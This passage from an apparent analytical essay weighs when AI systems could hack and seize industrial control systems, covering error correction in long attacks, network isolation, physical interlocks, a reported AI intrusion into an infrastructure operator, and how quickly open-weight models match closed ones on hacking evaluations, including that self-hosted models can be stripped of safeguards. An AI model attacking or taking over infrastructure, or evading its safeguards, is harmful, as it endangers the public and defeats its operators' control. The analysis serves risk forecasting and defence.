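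The argument is much weaker if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes. If it corrected 99 of every 100, it would complete the same 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. Hacking suits such correction because feedback is quick. The Zero Energy runs used tens of millions of tokens and still succeeded, which would be unlikely if errors inevitably accumulated.

LeCun's doubts carry more weight for physical equipment, where feedback is slow and a mistake may be irreversible. He thinks AI needs an internal model of how the world behaves, and most agents in PLCBench did struggle once one tank's level affected another's. But his objection is to language models, and he expects other designs to do better. Even if he is right, his argument is more a reason to doubt that language models will gain the missing capabilities than to doubt that any AI will.

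Isolation is a stronger obstacle. If a control network has no outside connection, or only a one-way gateway, even a highly intelligent intruder can't send it commands remotely. An attacker would have to get the code in another way, such as on a contractor's laptop or a USB drive. Stuxnet spread on USB drives, so an attack on an isolated network is possible, but an AI couldn't steer it remotely, as it would need to do to adapt inside an unfamiliar plant.

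This protects only networks that are really isolated, and the water systems attacked in July 2026 were exposed. A sceptic can reasonably say that AI will never remotely take over a plant whose owners keep it properly isolated.

Physical constraints work similarly. A float switch or a relief valve works whatever program the PLC is running, and an AI without robots or human helpers can't disable it. But a float switch prevents a flood by stopping the pump, so an attacker who only wants an outage may still succeed.

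A device's limited memory is a weaker reason to answer "never", because a model running elsewhere can control a device that doesn't have enough memory to hold one.

How plausible "never" is therefore depends on what the sceptic is denying. If the Swiss authorities are right, an AI had already broken into an infrastructure operator by November 2026. It is much easier to defend the claim that no AI will ever hold a whole country's infrastructure against its operators, because people would have to lose control at thousands of separate sites and fail to regain it by hand. But that claim also depends on how people build and staff their infrastructure, and it would be harder to defend if a country removed its manual controls and dismissed the technicians who knew how to use them.

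### From one laboratory to many attackers

All the dates so far are for the best models, which a few companies control. Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, anyone with suitable hardware can use it. CAISI points out that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with the same score and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On the longer attacks in AISI's ranges, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. The lag for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*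 reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

At a 4.7-month doubling time, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leader has a horizon about a third to just over half as long. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. With the longer lags of 2025, that could happen between March and July. Both ranges fall within Haigh's estimate of "during 2027", which also leaves room for some further delay.

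AISI warns against relying on this arithmetic. It measured the lag against closed models released up to February 2026, before the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. At the same lag, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The evidence so far suggests they didn't match it as early as August. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 couldn't exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run code of the attacker's choice, while the leading US models did so on 20 on average. GLM-5.3 was available by September, so a lag of 6 to 7 months would put it level with closed models released before Mythos Preview.

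The gap could also widen if open-weight developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Developers who rely on it may fall further behind on hacking as leading companies restrict what their models will say about the subject. But if someone stole and published a leading model's weights, the lag for that model would disappear at once.

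The lag helps defenders only if they can act within it. A plant that updates its controllers once a year could go without an update from the time a restricted model finds a flaw until an open-weight model that can exploit it is released.
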